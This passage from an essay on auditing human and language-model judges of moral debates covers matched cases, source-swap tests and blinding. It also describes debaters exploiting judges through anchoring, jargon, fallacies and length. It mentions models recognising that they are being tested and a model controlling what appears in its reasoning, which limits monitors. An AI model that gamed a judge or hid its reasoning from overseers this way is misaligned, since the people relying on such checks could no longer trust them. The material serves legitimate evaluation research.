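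A difference of zero can also hide a prejudice that both groups share. If Red and Blue supporters both gave the lie ten points more approval when the patient was Blue, the gap between the groups would be the same in both versions, even though both groups had let an excluded feature count. So the auditor should also pool the groups and compare approval of the two versions directly.

The difference of differences can mislead when shares are close to 0% or 100%. A label that pushes all judges equally hard towards mercy might raise approval from 50% to 73% in an evenly split group, but only from 90% to 96% in a group that mostly approved already. The difference of differences is then 17 percentage points, although both groups shifted by one unit in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses. Changing the scale would not remove the difference in the table above, because there the two groups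 move in opposite directions.

### Chip, Tyrone and the Iraq War

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, used this design on moral dilemmas. They first made something close to a relevance list by asking 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should influence a decision to harm some people for a greater good. Most students called the victim's birthday (92%), weight (90%), race (87%), nationality (87%) and gender (80%) irrelevant. They were divided over health (51% called it irrelevant) and how close the victim was to them socially (46%), and only 38% called age irrelevant. Political orientation did not reliably predict any of these answers.

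This suggests that people with opposed politics can agree on what to exclude, though the sample came from one campus. The remaining 13% thought that race could matter. If they acted on that view, they could create a small difference between versions without any double standard, which is one reason for the joint stage.

In the first experiment, 88 students read about a man who throws a large stranger in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half read that the stranger was Tyrone Payton and the people on the bus were members of the New York Philharmonic, while the other half read that he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names and orchestras suggested race without stating it. Participants rated whether the act was justified and moral, and how much they agreed with general principles, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let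 an innocent person die to save a larger number. Uhlmann and colleagues combined the answers into a score for consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it brings about the best outcome.

The more liberal participants endorsed consequentialism less when Tyrone was the one to die. The more conservative ones made no reliable distinction, although "conservative" is relative here, as the sample leaned left. The interaction, which is the regression's equivalent of the difference of differences, had a p-value of 0.03. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05.)

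A second experiment used a scenario without the orchestras. Its 176 participants, students and adults from a public area in Southern California, read about a crowded lifeboat and a man so badly injured that he would die anyway. The versions differed only in whether the man was named Chip or Tyrone. Liberals were again more willing to sacrifice Chip, and the interaction between participants' politics and the man's name again had a p-value of 0.03. When Uhlmann and colleagues asked the adults whether they would have answered differently had the man been of another race, 92% said no. The name was an imperfect cue to race, since 36% of those who read about Tyrone did not guess that he was Black.

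For a case more likely to tempt conservatives, Uhlmann and colleagues turned to the Iraq War, then in its early stages. They asked 144 students about military leaders who order an attack knowing that it may kill civilians but not intending to kill them. In one version, American forces attack insurgents and Iraqi civilians die. In the other, insurgents attack American forces and American civilians die. This time the conservatives changed their principles between versions, accepting the deaths more readily when the victims were Iraqi, while the liberals showed no reliable difference (p < 0.01 for the interaction). Conservatives also accepted civilian deaths more readily overall. Value weighting would produce that general gap, so only the change between versions is evidence of a double standard.

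Given these results, an auditor who had tested only race would have concluded that liberals were the biased judges, while one who had tested only the war would have concluded that conservatives were. A fair audit therefore needs to test several excluded features, chosen so that each camp is tempted to let at least one of them influence its judgment.

Participants in these experiments already had their own politics, so some other difference between liberals and conservatives might explain the pattern. The last experiment instead assigned an outlook at random. Before reading the war scenarios, 92 students unscrambled sentences, some of which contained either patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal" or multicultural ones such as "diversity" and "equal". The patriotic group endorsed the attack more when the victims were Iraqi, by 4.17 to 3.59 on a seven-point scale, but the groups did not reliably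 differ when the victims were American. This would be the best evidence that a motive causes the shift, but it is also the least certain, because the interaction had a p-value of 0.05 and other researchers have failed to reproduce many well-known effects of this kind of word priming.

### When people see both versions

A liberal participant could reply that she weighs the cases differently. She might believe that a Black man's life should count for more because of past injustices, in which case it is consistent to protect Tyrone and sacrifice Chip. Random assignment can't rule this out, because a sincere belief would produce the same difference between the two groups of readers as bias would.

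Uhlmann and colleagues tested the reply by giving 38 students both versions of the trolley case on separate pages, with Tyrone first for some and Chip first for others. If liberals believed that Tyrone's life should count for more, they would have answered the two versions differently. Nearly everyone answered them similarly. The correlation between a person's first and second scores was 0.98, and 24 of the 38 gave both versions the same score. In written answers, every participant said that race should play no part in such a decision.

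The effect of reading order is equally informative. On a scale where zero is the sample average, liberals who read about Tyrone first scored −0.45 for his case and −0.51 for Chip's, while liberals who read about Chip first scored 0.19 for both. Both groups read the same two stories, but on average they disagreed about each one. No weighting of race explains this, because someone who thinks Tyrone's life should count for more ought to favour him whichever case comes first. These liberals instead carried a principle over from the first case to the second.

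The evidence for the order effect is weaker than the evidence for consistency. The analysis has 68 degrees of freedom for error, which is possible with 38 people only if each person's two scores count as separate observations. Since the two scores were almost identical, counting each person once would roughly halve the test statistic, from 4.82 to 2.41, and raise the p-value from 0.032 to about 0.13. The evidence for a bias therefore comes largely from the first two experiments, while this one shows that people would not defend the bias.

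Those experiments are also small, with fewer than 180 participants each, and several of the key p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.05. A real effect of reasonable size would normally produce some much smaller p-values, and a string of results just under the threshold often means that the true effect is weaker than it looks. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication. The design is sound even if the findings don't replicate, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of the effects or to assume that the same features would sway judges today.

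### Judges, lawyers and the public

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger matched-case experiment, reported in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*. They asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide two legal cases as if they were the judge. The law was ambiguous in both cases. Each participant saw one version of each case, and the versions differed only in the cause that one party stood for.

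In the first case, the defendants had left 400 large refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border, where the law forbids depositing junk or debris. Depending on the version, they were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally or construction workers building a fence to keep those people out. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing this was illegal, and the court had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence. The centre offered information on abortion in one version and counselled women against it in the other.

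After the cases, participants answered four questions about their cultural outlook, two on hierarchy and equality and two on how far individuals should fend for themselves. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical individualists to be harsher on the aid workers and egalitarian communitarians to be harsher on the fence builders. The table shows how many participants found a violation in the water case.

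| Participants | Outlook | Aid workers | Fence builders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hierarchical individualist | 77% | 41% | +36 points |
| Public | Egalitarian communitarian | 52% | 74% | −22 points |
| Lawyers | Hierarchical individualist | 40% | 33% | +7 points |
| Lawyers | Egalitarian communitarian | 33% | 25% | +8 points |

The difference of differences is 58 points for the public and −1 for the lawyers. The hierarchical lawyers were somewhat stricter than the egalitarian ones, by 7 points in one version and 8 in the other. One would expect a steady gap like this if the two camps read statutes a little differently and applied their readings to everybody.

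Kahan and colleagues combined the two cases to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their own cultural side. This is roughly half the difference of differences. The estimate was 22 percentage points for the public (± 6), 12 for law students (± 14), 2 for lawyers (± 14) and −5 for judges (± 12). The judges' figure is negative, but it is too close to zero to show that they leaned against their own side.

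That is strong evidence that the judges were less biased than the public, and weaker evidence that they were unbiased. The judges' interval extends to +7 points, and debaters could learn to exploit an advantage of that size over thousands of verdicts. Kahan and colleagues also calculated that the results were 20 times more likely if judges were unaffected than if the true effect was 10 points, but only 2.7 times more likely than if it was 5. For lawyers, they could not tell from the data whether the effect was 5 points or zero.

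The participants also rated how serious various risks were, including climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. The judges and lawyers split along cultural lines on these risks, much as everyone else did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from identity-protective cognition only when they reason about law. They call the trained ability to recognise what matters in a case "situation sense", a term from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn.

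The two parts of that conclusion are not equally well supported. The legal cases had matched versions but the risk ratings did not, so a judge who rates climate change as a minor risk might be protecting an identity, or might have read different evidence or care about different harms. The judges were also volunteers, and people who become judges may have been more impartial to begin with. The law students' intermediate score is consistent with the idea that training helps, but is too imprecise to show that it does.

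An institution that wants lawyers to judge moral debates should test them on matched cases of its own. Lawyers may well be better at ignoring an excluded feature when rules specify what to consider, but no statute governs a debate about lying to a dying patient. Kahan and colleagues also trace professional judgment to years of assessing one's own successes and failures, which judges of moral debates can rarely do without an answer key.

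### Versions that differ in something relevant

Matched cases can't show a double standard if the two versions differ in a way that justifies different verdicts. Kahan and colleagues give an example from experiments in which Wistrich and colleagues tested whether sympathy sways judges. In one problem, a defendant relied on a law that allowed medical marijuana for a serious or debilitating condition. In the sympathetic version he had severe pain from bone cancer, while in the unsympathetic version he had occasional mild seizures, which he described in his affidavit as not debilitating. Judges who ruled for the first defendant and against the second may have felt sympathy, but they were also following the law.

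The Iraq scenarios have the same weakness. They swap the attackers as well as the victims, so a conservative who thought the American campaign just and the insurgency unjust could accept the deaths in one version and condemn them in the other without being inconsistent. The students who called nationality irrelevant had not said that the justice of a cause was irrelevant. A cleaner pair would have kept the American attack and changed only the nationality of the civilians nearby.

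A name can signal more than the auditor intends. "Chip Ellsworth III" suggests inherited wealth as well as race, and liberals may have been reacting partly to the wealth. Using several names for each race, some of them plainly working-class, would separate the effects of race and class. It would also guard against accidental differences in wording, which can shift verdicts because moral judgment is highly sensitive to context (Bartels, 2008). An effect that appears across ten different pairs is much less likely to come from a quirk in one of them.

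Before using a pair, the auditor can ask people who hold each moral view to list every difference between the two cases, and rewrite the pair if either side would count any difference besides the tested feature as a reason. If people object to treating the tested feature as irrelevant, the dispute is about what belongs on the relevance list. The auditor can also add a third version that doesn't mention the feature. In the doctor debate, a version that doesn't state the patient's party would show whether Red supporters are protecting Red patients, neglecting Blue ones, or both.

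### Judges who recognise the test

The joint stage has its own weakness, which is that the 38 students read two almost identical stories one page apart, and any of them could have guessed what the experiment was about. They had instructions not to turn back to the first story, but they are unlikely to have forgotten it. Some of the near-perfect consistency may therefore come from a wish to look consistent, or not to look racist. A student who privately thought Tyrone's life should count for more would have had good reason to hide it.

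If a judge feigns consistency, the auditor learns that the judge expects others to find the difference in treatment indefensible, but not whether the judge agrees. Anonymous answers reduce the incentive to pretend. The auditor can also present the versions several weeks apart, with other debates in between, and change incidental details, though those changes might alter something relevant.

Judges are less likely to recognize a test under separate evaluation, but they still can. For example, a judge who reads about Tyrone Payton in a dilemma about sacrifice may suspect a test of racial prejudice and make a point of protecting him. In an audit, the excluded feature should be one of many details in the case, and the test debates should look like the judge's ordinary work.

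### From the group to the individual

In the worked example, approval among Red supporters was 16 points higher for a Blue patient than for a Red one. If those percentages are accurate for the group, at least 16% of its members would have changed their verdict had the patient belonged to the other party. The true share could be larger, because some judges may have changed in the opposite direction, which would reduce the gap. Nobody can tell which judges would have changed their verdict, because each gave only one.

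The group result can justify changes to the process, such as removing the patient's party from future transcripts or balancing the panel, but not dismissing a particular Red supporter, who may be among the majority that the label did not affect.

To test an individual judge, the auditor needs many verdicts from her. Suppose she hears 40 different debates, and the patient belongs to her own party in a random 20 of them and to the other party in the rest. If she rules for mercy about half the time, the 95% interval for the difference between her mercy rates in the two sets is about ±31 percentage points. Judging 40 debates is a lot of work, and the auditor would detect a double standard only in a judge whose verdicts follow the party label very closely.

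Language model judges are much easier to test individually. The auditor can present the two versions in separate conversations, so the model has no record of the first when it reads the second. Suppose a model judges 200 debates in both versions and changes its verdict in 30, favouring the Red patient in 24 and the Blue patient in 6. If the model were merely inconsistent, the changes should split about evenly, like 30 coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 700 such tests. The finding applies only to that model under those instructions.

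### Paired prompts for language models

AI developers already use a similar method to check their models for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair are requests for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an argument about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

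Developers have since released newer models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again has a section on political even-handedness.

The grader in such a test has to judge what equal treatment means. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response only said the issue was complex and never did what the prompt asked, or one side got the more persuasive answer. On single pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but two graders can agree because they miss the same problems.

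OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five prompts on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grader scores each response from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier ones. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but were more biased on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

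That asymmetry is hard to interpret because the prompts are not matched cases. The charged liberal prompt on border policy is a question about why the country pays for racist militarisation while children die seeking asylum. Its conservative counterpart is about why the country doesn't use the military against an invasion. The prompts contain different factual claims and different questions, so a difference between the responses could come from the models or the prompts. Anthropic's pairs are closer to a matched design, but the best case for one health policy may be stronger than the best case for another.

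Neither test shows whether a model would be a fair judge of moral debates. Both assess how a model helps or answers users and treat balance between political sides as the goal. A judge has to name a winner, and a model that gave each side half the verdicts regardless of the arguments would be useless. Anthropic also notes that its test covers only single responses to short prompts, mostly about American politics, but a debate transcript may be many pages long. To adapt the method, an auditor should keep the exchange fixed, change one excluded feature of the case, and compare the verdicts.

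The auditor should also write new pairs and keep them private. Anthropic has published its prompts and trains Claude to be even-handed, so a high score might partly reflect familiarity with this type of question. Separate conversations stop a model from comparing the two versions, but it may still recognise that a case looks like a test. Reading its reasoning for signs of this may not be enough. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking, the reasoning it writes before answering. A safer method is to take real debates from the model's normal workload and alter one excluded detail in each.

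## Testing whether the speaker's identity or style changes the verdict

Matched cases show whether a judge treats two patients differently, but they would not expose Tom, who favours the debater claiming to speak for Tom's party, whoever the patient is. To catch him, an auditor has to keep the patient and the arguments fixed and change what he knows about who is arguing. A similar test works for debating style.

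### The source-swap test

The auditor prepares three versions of one transcript. The first names no author for either side, the second names the true authors, and the third names false ones. The auditor assigns the versions to judges in the same way as matched cases.

The unsigned version is the baseline, and comparing it with the correctly signed one shows how much names affect verdicts in ordinary use. The falsely signed version tests judges who work out the author for themselves. Suppose a judge recognises an unsigned argument as the work of her party's think tank and favours it for that reason. She will give the same verdict when the true name appears, so she will look impartial across the first two versions, and only the false name can reveal her bias.

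Testers should also swap the party labels between the two sides of a debate. One version of the doctor debate might present the mercy case as the Red party's position and the honesty case as the Blue party's, and another might reverse them. Judges who ignore parties will rule for mercy equally often in both. If Red supporters favour whichever side has the Red label, versions with only one side labelled will show whether they are rewarding their own party or punishing the other.

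False labels deceive the judges, so the auditor should tell human judges about them afterwards. Nobody should use verdicts on falsely labelled debates for training or oversight.

### Party labels and human judges

In *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave students with strong political views a fabricated newspaper report about a welfare policy. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, housing subsidies and full medical insurance. The stringent version paid $250 a month, offered no food stamps or housing, and stopped for good after 18 months. The report also stated that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse.

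On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the policy 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. The policy's generosity had no reliable effect on this gap in either group.

The students might have had no firm view about welfare payments, so these figures alone don't show that they ignored their own values. The second experiment therefore included a condition without party labels. In that condition, liberals preferred the generous policy to the stringent one, by 4.75 to 3.31. With labels, they preferred a stringent policy backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, by 5.00 to 3.20. Conservatives who saw both policies side by side in a third experiment showed the same reversal. So the students could tell which policy suited their values, but the party label overrode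 that preference.

The students also denied that the party labels had influenced them. Asked what had shaped their opinions in the first experiment, they rated the policy's details 5.71 out of 7, their own philosophy of government 5.88, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican 3.25. Students in the third experiment who saw party labels remembered about as many details as those who didn't, so carelessness doesn't explain the effect. In the last experiment, Cohen found that the label changed how liberals understood a job training programme. When they read that Democrats opposed it, they thought less about good wages and more about menial work. Tom's loyalty might work in the same way, by changing his view of the facts or of which values are at stake, rather than by adding a separate bonus.

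The samples were small, and Cohen picked students who felt strongly about welfare. The party labels also came with quotations from politicians, so some students may have been responding to the arguments in those quotations. Cohen checked this with 29 more liberals, who saw only the percentages. Their support for the generous policy was 5.20 without a label and 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it. Support still fell, but by 1.13 points rather than the 1.55 in the second experiment.

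Later work suggests that party labels usually matter less than this. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that on many issues American voters respond at least as much to a policy's content as to its sponsor, and that labels matter most when the policy is unfamiliar or hard to place ideologically. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about the policy weakened the influence of party labels, but effortful thinking alone did not. If that carries over to debates, telling Tom to think harder would do little, but a detailed exchange might help. Relying on detail would be risky, though, because Cohen's students had plenty of it and followed their party anyway.

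### Language models as judges

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a source-swap test on four models: o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, for 4,800 in total. Every model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

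When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points in Grok 2, 2.6 in o3-mini and 4.5 in Mistral, though Mistral's drop could have been due to chance. Labels that distinguished humans from language models changed average ratings by less than one point.

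Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judged each statement by the view they expected someone of the source's nationality to hold. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare was 95% when the source was a person and 0% when it was an American. A simple dislike of Chinese sources wouldn't explain that result, or why a Chinese source slightly raised DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement on the war in Gaza.

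If a source label helps some arguments and hurts others, an audit that averages over many arguments can find an effect close to zero even though the label changes many verdicts. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes a preregistered study that addresses this problem by pairing each of two arguments with each of two sources. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of one argument about national security and another about civil rights, each attributed to either the anti-war group CODEPINK or the College Republicans.

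| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The difference of differences is −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301. A fixed dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered the ratings of both texts by the same amount, and a difference in quality between the texts would have affected both sources equally. Neither can produce a nonzero difference of differences, so the effect of the source depended on what the text argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed smaller effects of this kind on some Swiss and German topics, while GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 on every pair. The study did not test unsigned texts, so it can't show whether the CODEPINK label lowered the rating or the College Republicans label raised it.

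Language models may also favour arguments labelled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. Germani and Spitale found the opposite for three of their four models, which agreed less with statements labelled as their own than with unsigned ones. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) used texts by a human author and put the label only in the filename. Some bias remained, but it was weaker and had no clear direction. An auditor therefore can't assume that a given judge favours work labelled as its own, or predict the direction of any bias.

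Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for swapping the speaker's details and checking whether the verdict changes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant details about authors and counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned them. GPT-4o mentioned the author's education in 2.5% of its explanations, and a Qwen model mentioned it in 76%. The author's age shifted verdicts strongly, but the judges almost never mentioned it. The shifts were larger for creative writing than for explanatory answers. This is worrying for moral debates, where the criteria are at least as open as in creative writing.

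Human judges may react differently when they know that an argument comes from an AI. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The fallacious comments received an average rating of 3.35 from participants who believed a human wrote them, 2.53 from those who believed an AI did, and 2.40 from those given no information about the source. The label made no difference to the ratings of sound comments, and three language models gave the comments similar ratings under every label.

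Compared with no label, the human label made people more lenient towards bad reasoning, but the AI label did not make them harsher. In a debate between a human and an AI, that leniency would favour a human who argued badly. However, Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose fairly neutral topics, and people might have stronger feelings about an AI that argues for deceiving dying people.

### When the speaker's identity is evidence

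A verdict can legitimately depend on who is speaking. Loi distinguishes claims that a judge can check directly from claims the judge has to take on trust. Anyone can inspect a mathematical proof, so it makes no difference who wrote it. A report of what happens on a hospital ward is testimony, and its credibility depends on whether the speaker was there, is usually accurate and has a reason to lie. Most arguments contain both kinds of claim, and Loi recommends treating them separately.

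| Part of the doctor debate | Should the source count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker reports that patients on her ward usually believe reassurance | Yes, until someone checks the report | The judge depends on her honesty and experience |
| A debater cites a medical study that the judge can't look up | Yes | A debater with a record of inventing studies deserves less trust |
| If a lie that spares distress and harms nobody is permissible, and this lie does spare distress and harms nobody, then it is permissible | No | The judge can see that the conclusion follows, though the premises may be false |
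| The honesty debater concedes that the truth will cause great distress | Somewhat | The concession hurts the debater's own case |
| The Red party endorses the mercy case | No | The relevance list excludes it |

The concession counts as evidence because people seldom make false statements against their own interest. Cohen's students may have reasoned this way, since they rated a policy higher when it came from the party less likely to propose it. But a debater can also concede a small point to seem honest, so a judge should ask how much the concession weakened the debater's case.

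A speaker's reliability can legitimately reverse a verdict. The earlier judge rules for mercy when 8q − 6 is greater than zero, where q is the chance that the patient will believe the lie. She starts with q at 0.5, so her total is −2 and the doctor may not lie. Then a nurse who is right about such things 80% of the time says the patient will believe it. This raises q to 0.8 and the total to +0.4, so the doctor may lie. The same statement from someone who is right only half the time would leave q at 0.5.

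To separate this reasoning from loyalty, the auditor can add a statement to every version of the transcript, agreed by both debaters, that the patient has an 80% chance of believing the lie. The speaker's reliability on that point then no longer matters. If changing the speaker still changes the verdict, the judge is relying on the speaker's identity for some other reason, which the auditor can investigate.

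Judges should also keep doubts about a label separate from their opinion of the argument. The model's evaluation of the national security argument under CODEPINK's name included doubt that the group would have written it. That doubt may be sensible, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. An auditor can ask for separate answers on how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source made the argument. False labels work best when the named source could plausibly have argued for either side.

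A defender of moral expertise can object that the table gives the source too small a role. Someone who has spent years with dying patients, or who once discovered that a doctor had lied to them, may see what is wrong with the lie more clearly than a judge who has only read about it. Their conclusion would then be evidence in itself, even if they couldn't fully explain it. Loi allows for something similar, called epistemic standing. An oncologist has a better claim than a nutritionist to be heard on chemotherapy because of what their work lets each of them know.

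Much of what lived experience offers is testimony of this kind. A former patient can report how it felt to find out about the lie, and a judge may reasonably believe that report over a debater's guess. It is harder to argue that experience makes someone an authority on how much honesty should count against comfort. People trust oncologists partly because patients' outcomes confirm or refute their predictions, but without an answer key, a person's moral rankings can't be checked this way.

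An auditor can test whether judges defer to experience consistently without deciding whether moral experts exist. Judges can state beforehand what experience they will defer to, and the auditor can then attribute arguments on either side to speakers who have it. A judge who gives extra credit to a hospice nurse arguing for mercy should give similar credit to one arguing for honesty. If only the first gets extra credit, something other than the nurse's experience probably persuaded the judge.

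### Swapping the style of argument

A debater can also exploit a judge without naming any source. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect, one of whom was guilty. In the altered debates, one debater's arguments and rebuttals used a style meant to exploit a weakness in the judge: repeating an early piece of information (anchoring), fallacies, jargon, or greater length. In some of these debates, the debater accusing the culprit used the style, and in the rest, the opponent did. The study used 68 debates, including four unaltered ones for comparison, and each of 369 human judges decided one.

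Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts with the model

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX

Y is 1 if the judge chooses side A and 0 otherwise. X is +1 if side A has the special style, −1 if side B has it, and 0 if neither does. The logit is the log-odds of choosing side A, so α measures how far judges lean towards that side when nobody uses the style, and β measures how far the style moves them. To express the effect in percentage points, Liu and colleagues take half the difference between the probability of choosing A when A has the style and the probability when B has it:

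Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns log-odds back into a probability.

The styles moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these was statistically significant by itself, because each style appeared in only about a quarter of the altered debates. The study therefore supports an overall effect but not a ranking of the styles.

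For an auditor of moral debates, the most useful feature of this model is that it doesn't use the true culprit. The auditor can estimate β from just the judge's choice and a record of which side the auditor altered. Liu and colleagues needed the mystery's solution to measure accuracy, but they could have estimated the effect of style without knowing it.

Suppose an auditor rewrites one side of the doctor debate in heavy medical jargon without changing its reasons. Side A argues for mercy. In each of two panels of 300 judges, 100 judges read each version. The table shows the share who rule for mercy.

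| Panel | Jargon on honesty side | No jargon | Jargon on mercy side | α | β | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards mercy | 49% | 60% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 10.5 points |
| Leans towards honesty | 22% | 30% | 40% | −0.84 | 0.43 | 9.0 points |

The panels disagree about the doctor, and α reflects that disagreement. Their β values are almost the same because jargon sways both panels about equally. In the first panel, Δ is half the difference between 70 and 49, or 10.5 points, with a 95% interval of about ±6.6 points. The auditor can report that jargon affected the verdicts without saying which panel was right about the lie.

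The same model can analyse party labels if X is +1 when the mercy side has the judge's own party label and −1 when the honesty side has it. If X instead marked the side with the Red label, Red and Blue supporters would shift β in opposite directions, and the pooled estimate could be near zero even if both groups were biased. The model also assumes that a label or style helps both sides equally in log-odds. If it helps only one of them, the auditor should estimate a separate effect for each side.

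A positive β is evidence of error only if the altered feature should not have affected the verdict. In the detective debates, the longer version contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge could fairly give some weight. The problem is harder in moral debates, where a vivid description of the patient's fear may manipulate the judge or help the judge understand how the truth could hurt the patient. As with matched cases, supporters of both sides should check the rewritten transcript for new reasons, and the relevance list should cover style.

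The 8.6-point figure also depends on how Liu and colleagues chose their debates. They kept an altered version only if it moved at least one of six language model judges towards the altered side and moved none away. Otherwise, they regenerated it. Average jargon or padding would probably have less effect. But a debater in training also keeps whatever wins, so the selected versions may be a reasonable guide to what judges would eventually face.

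Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the altered side when asked afterwards. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the style may have made them less susceptible to it, but judges who had already rejected an argument may also have been more willing to call it biased. This comparison therefore doesn't test whether warning judges to watch for rhetoric would help.

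### What blinding can and can't remove

If names change verdicts, one remedy is blinding, which means removing the names. Blinding takes little effort and removes any cue that appears only in the label. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, published by the German science news service idw, also suggests asking a model to score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately, to keep the evaluation focused on content.

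Judges can often guess the source of an argument from its conclusion, and blinding can't help when they do. For example, if everyone knows that the Red party campaigns for a doctor's right to withhold bad news, Tom will recognise his party's position without a label. An auditor can still test whether loyalty affects Tom's verdicts by randomly assigning party labels to arguments on questions where the parties have no known position.

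Language models are much better at guessing who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single unsigned text and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. Rewriting human texts with AI only partly hid who wrote them. Models did badly with obscure authors, and Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported as completely unfamiliar.

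A language model judge may therefore recognise a debater built by its own developer, even in an unsigned transcript. Desai and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show that a judge makes such guesses unprompted or lets them affect its verdict. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) adds that models can use traces of authorship that human reviewers can't reliably detect in anonymised scientific writing. A model may therefore find clues to a transcript's author even when a human auditor finds none.

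Style can also disadvantage a speaker the judge hasn't identified. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six language models rated emails without information about the writers, and all six marked down those by non-native speakers. Removing names from the doctor debate would not protect a witness who writes in a second language. The auditor could have both sides rewritten in the same plain style, then ask each writer to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

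To find out how well blinding worked, the auditor can ask judges after the verdict who they think made each argument. If there are two parties to choose from and half the judges name the right one, they are doing no better than chance. If most get it right, finding no difference between the signed and unsigned versions is weak evidence that they are impartial. Judges may also guess a source that fits the verdict they already reached, so the guesses alone don't prove that the source influenced them.

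Blinding also removes information that judges should have. Without names, a judge can't discount claims from a debater that has fabricated evidence before, or give proper weight to a concession from someone with much to lose. "Patients would rather not know" means something different coming from a hospice nurse than from the hospital's lawyer. A separate checker could assess the factual claims with the names visible, then pass the findings to a judge who doesn't see the names. Another solution is to replace each name with the relevant facts about the speaker. For example, "a nurse with twenty years in palliative care" gives the judge a reason to trust her report from the ward without revealing which party she votes for.

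## Asking the same judge the same question again

An auditor can test a judge for a double standard or for loyalty to a speaker by changing one excluded feature of a debate. The auditor can also have her judge the same debate twice, for example by reading the doctor debate again after a week. If her verdict comes from a stable value weighting, she should reach it both times, even if the question is reworded without changing its meaning or the speaking order is reversed. Unless the debate was nearly tied or she has since gained a good reason to change her mind, reversing her verdict breaks the norm of coherence.

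### How often people reverse themselves

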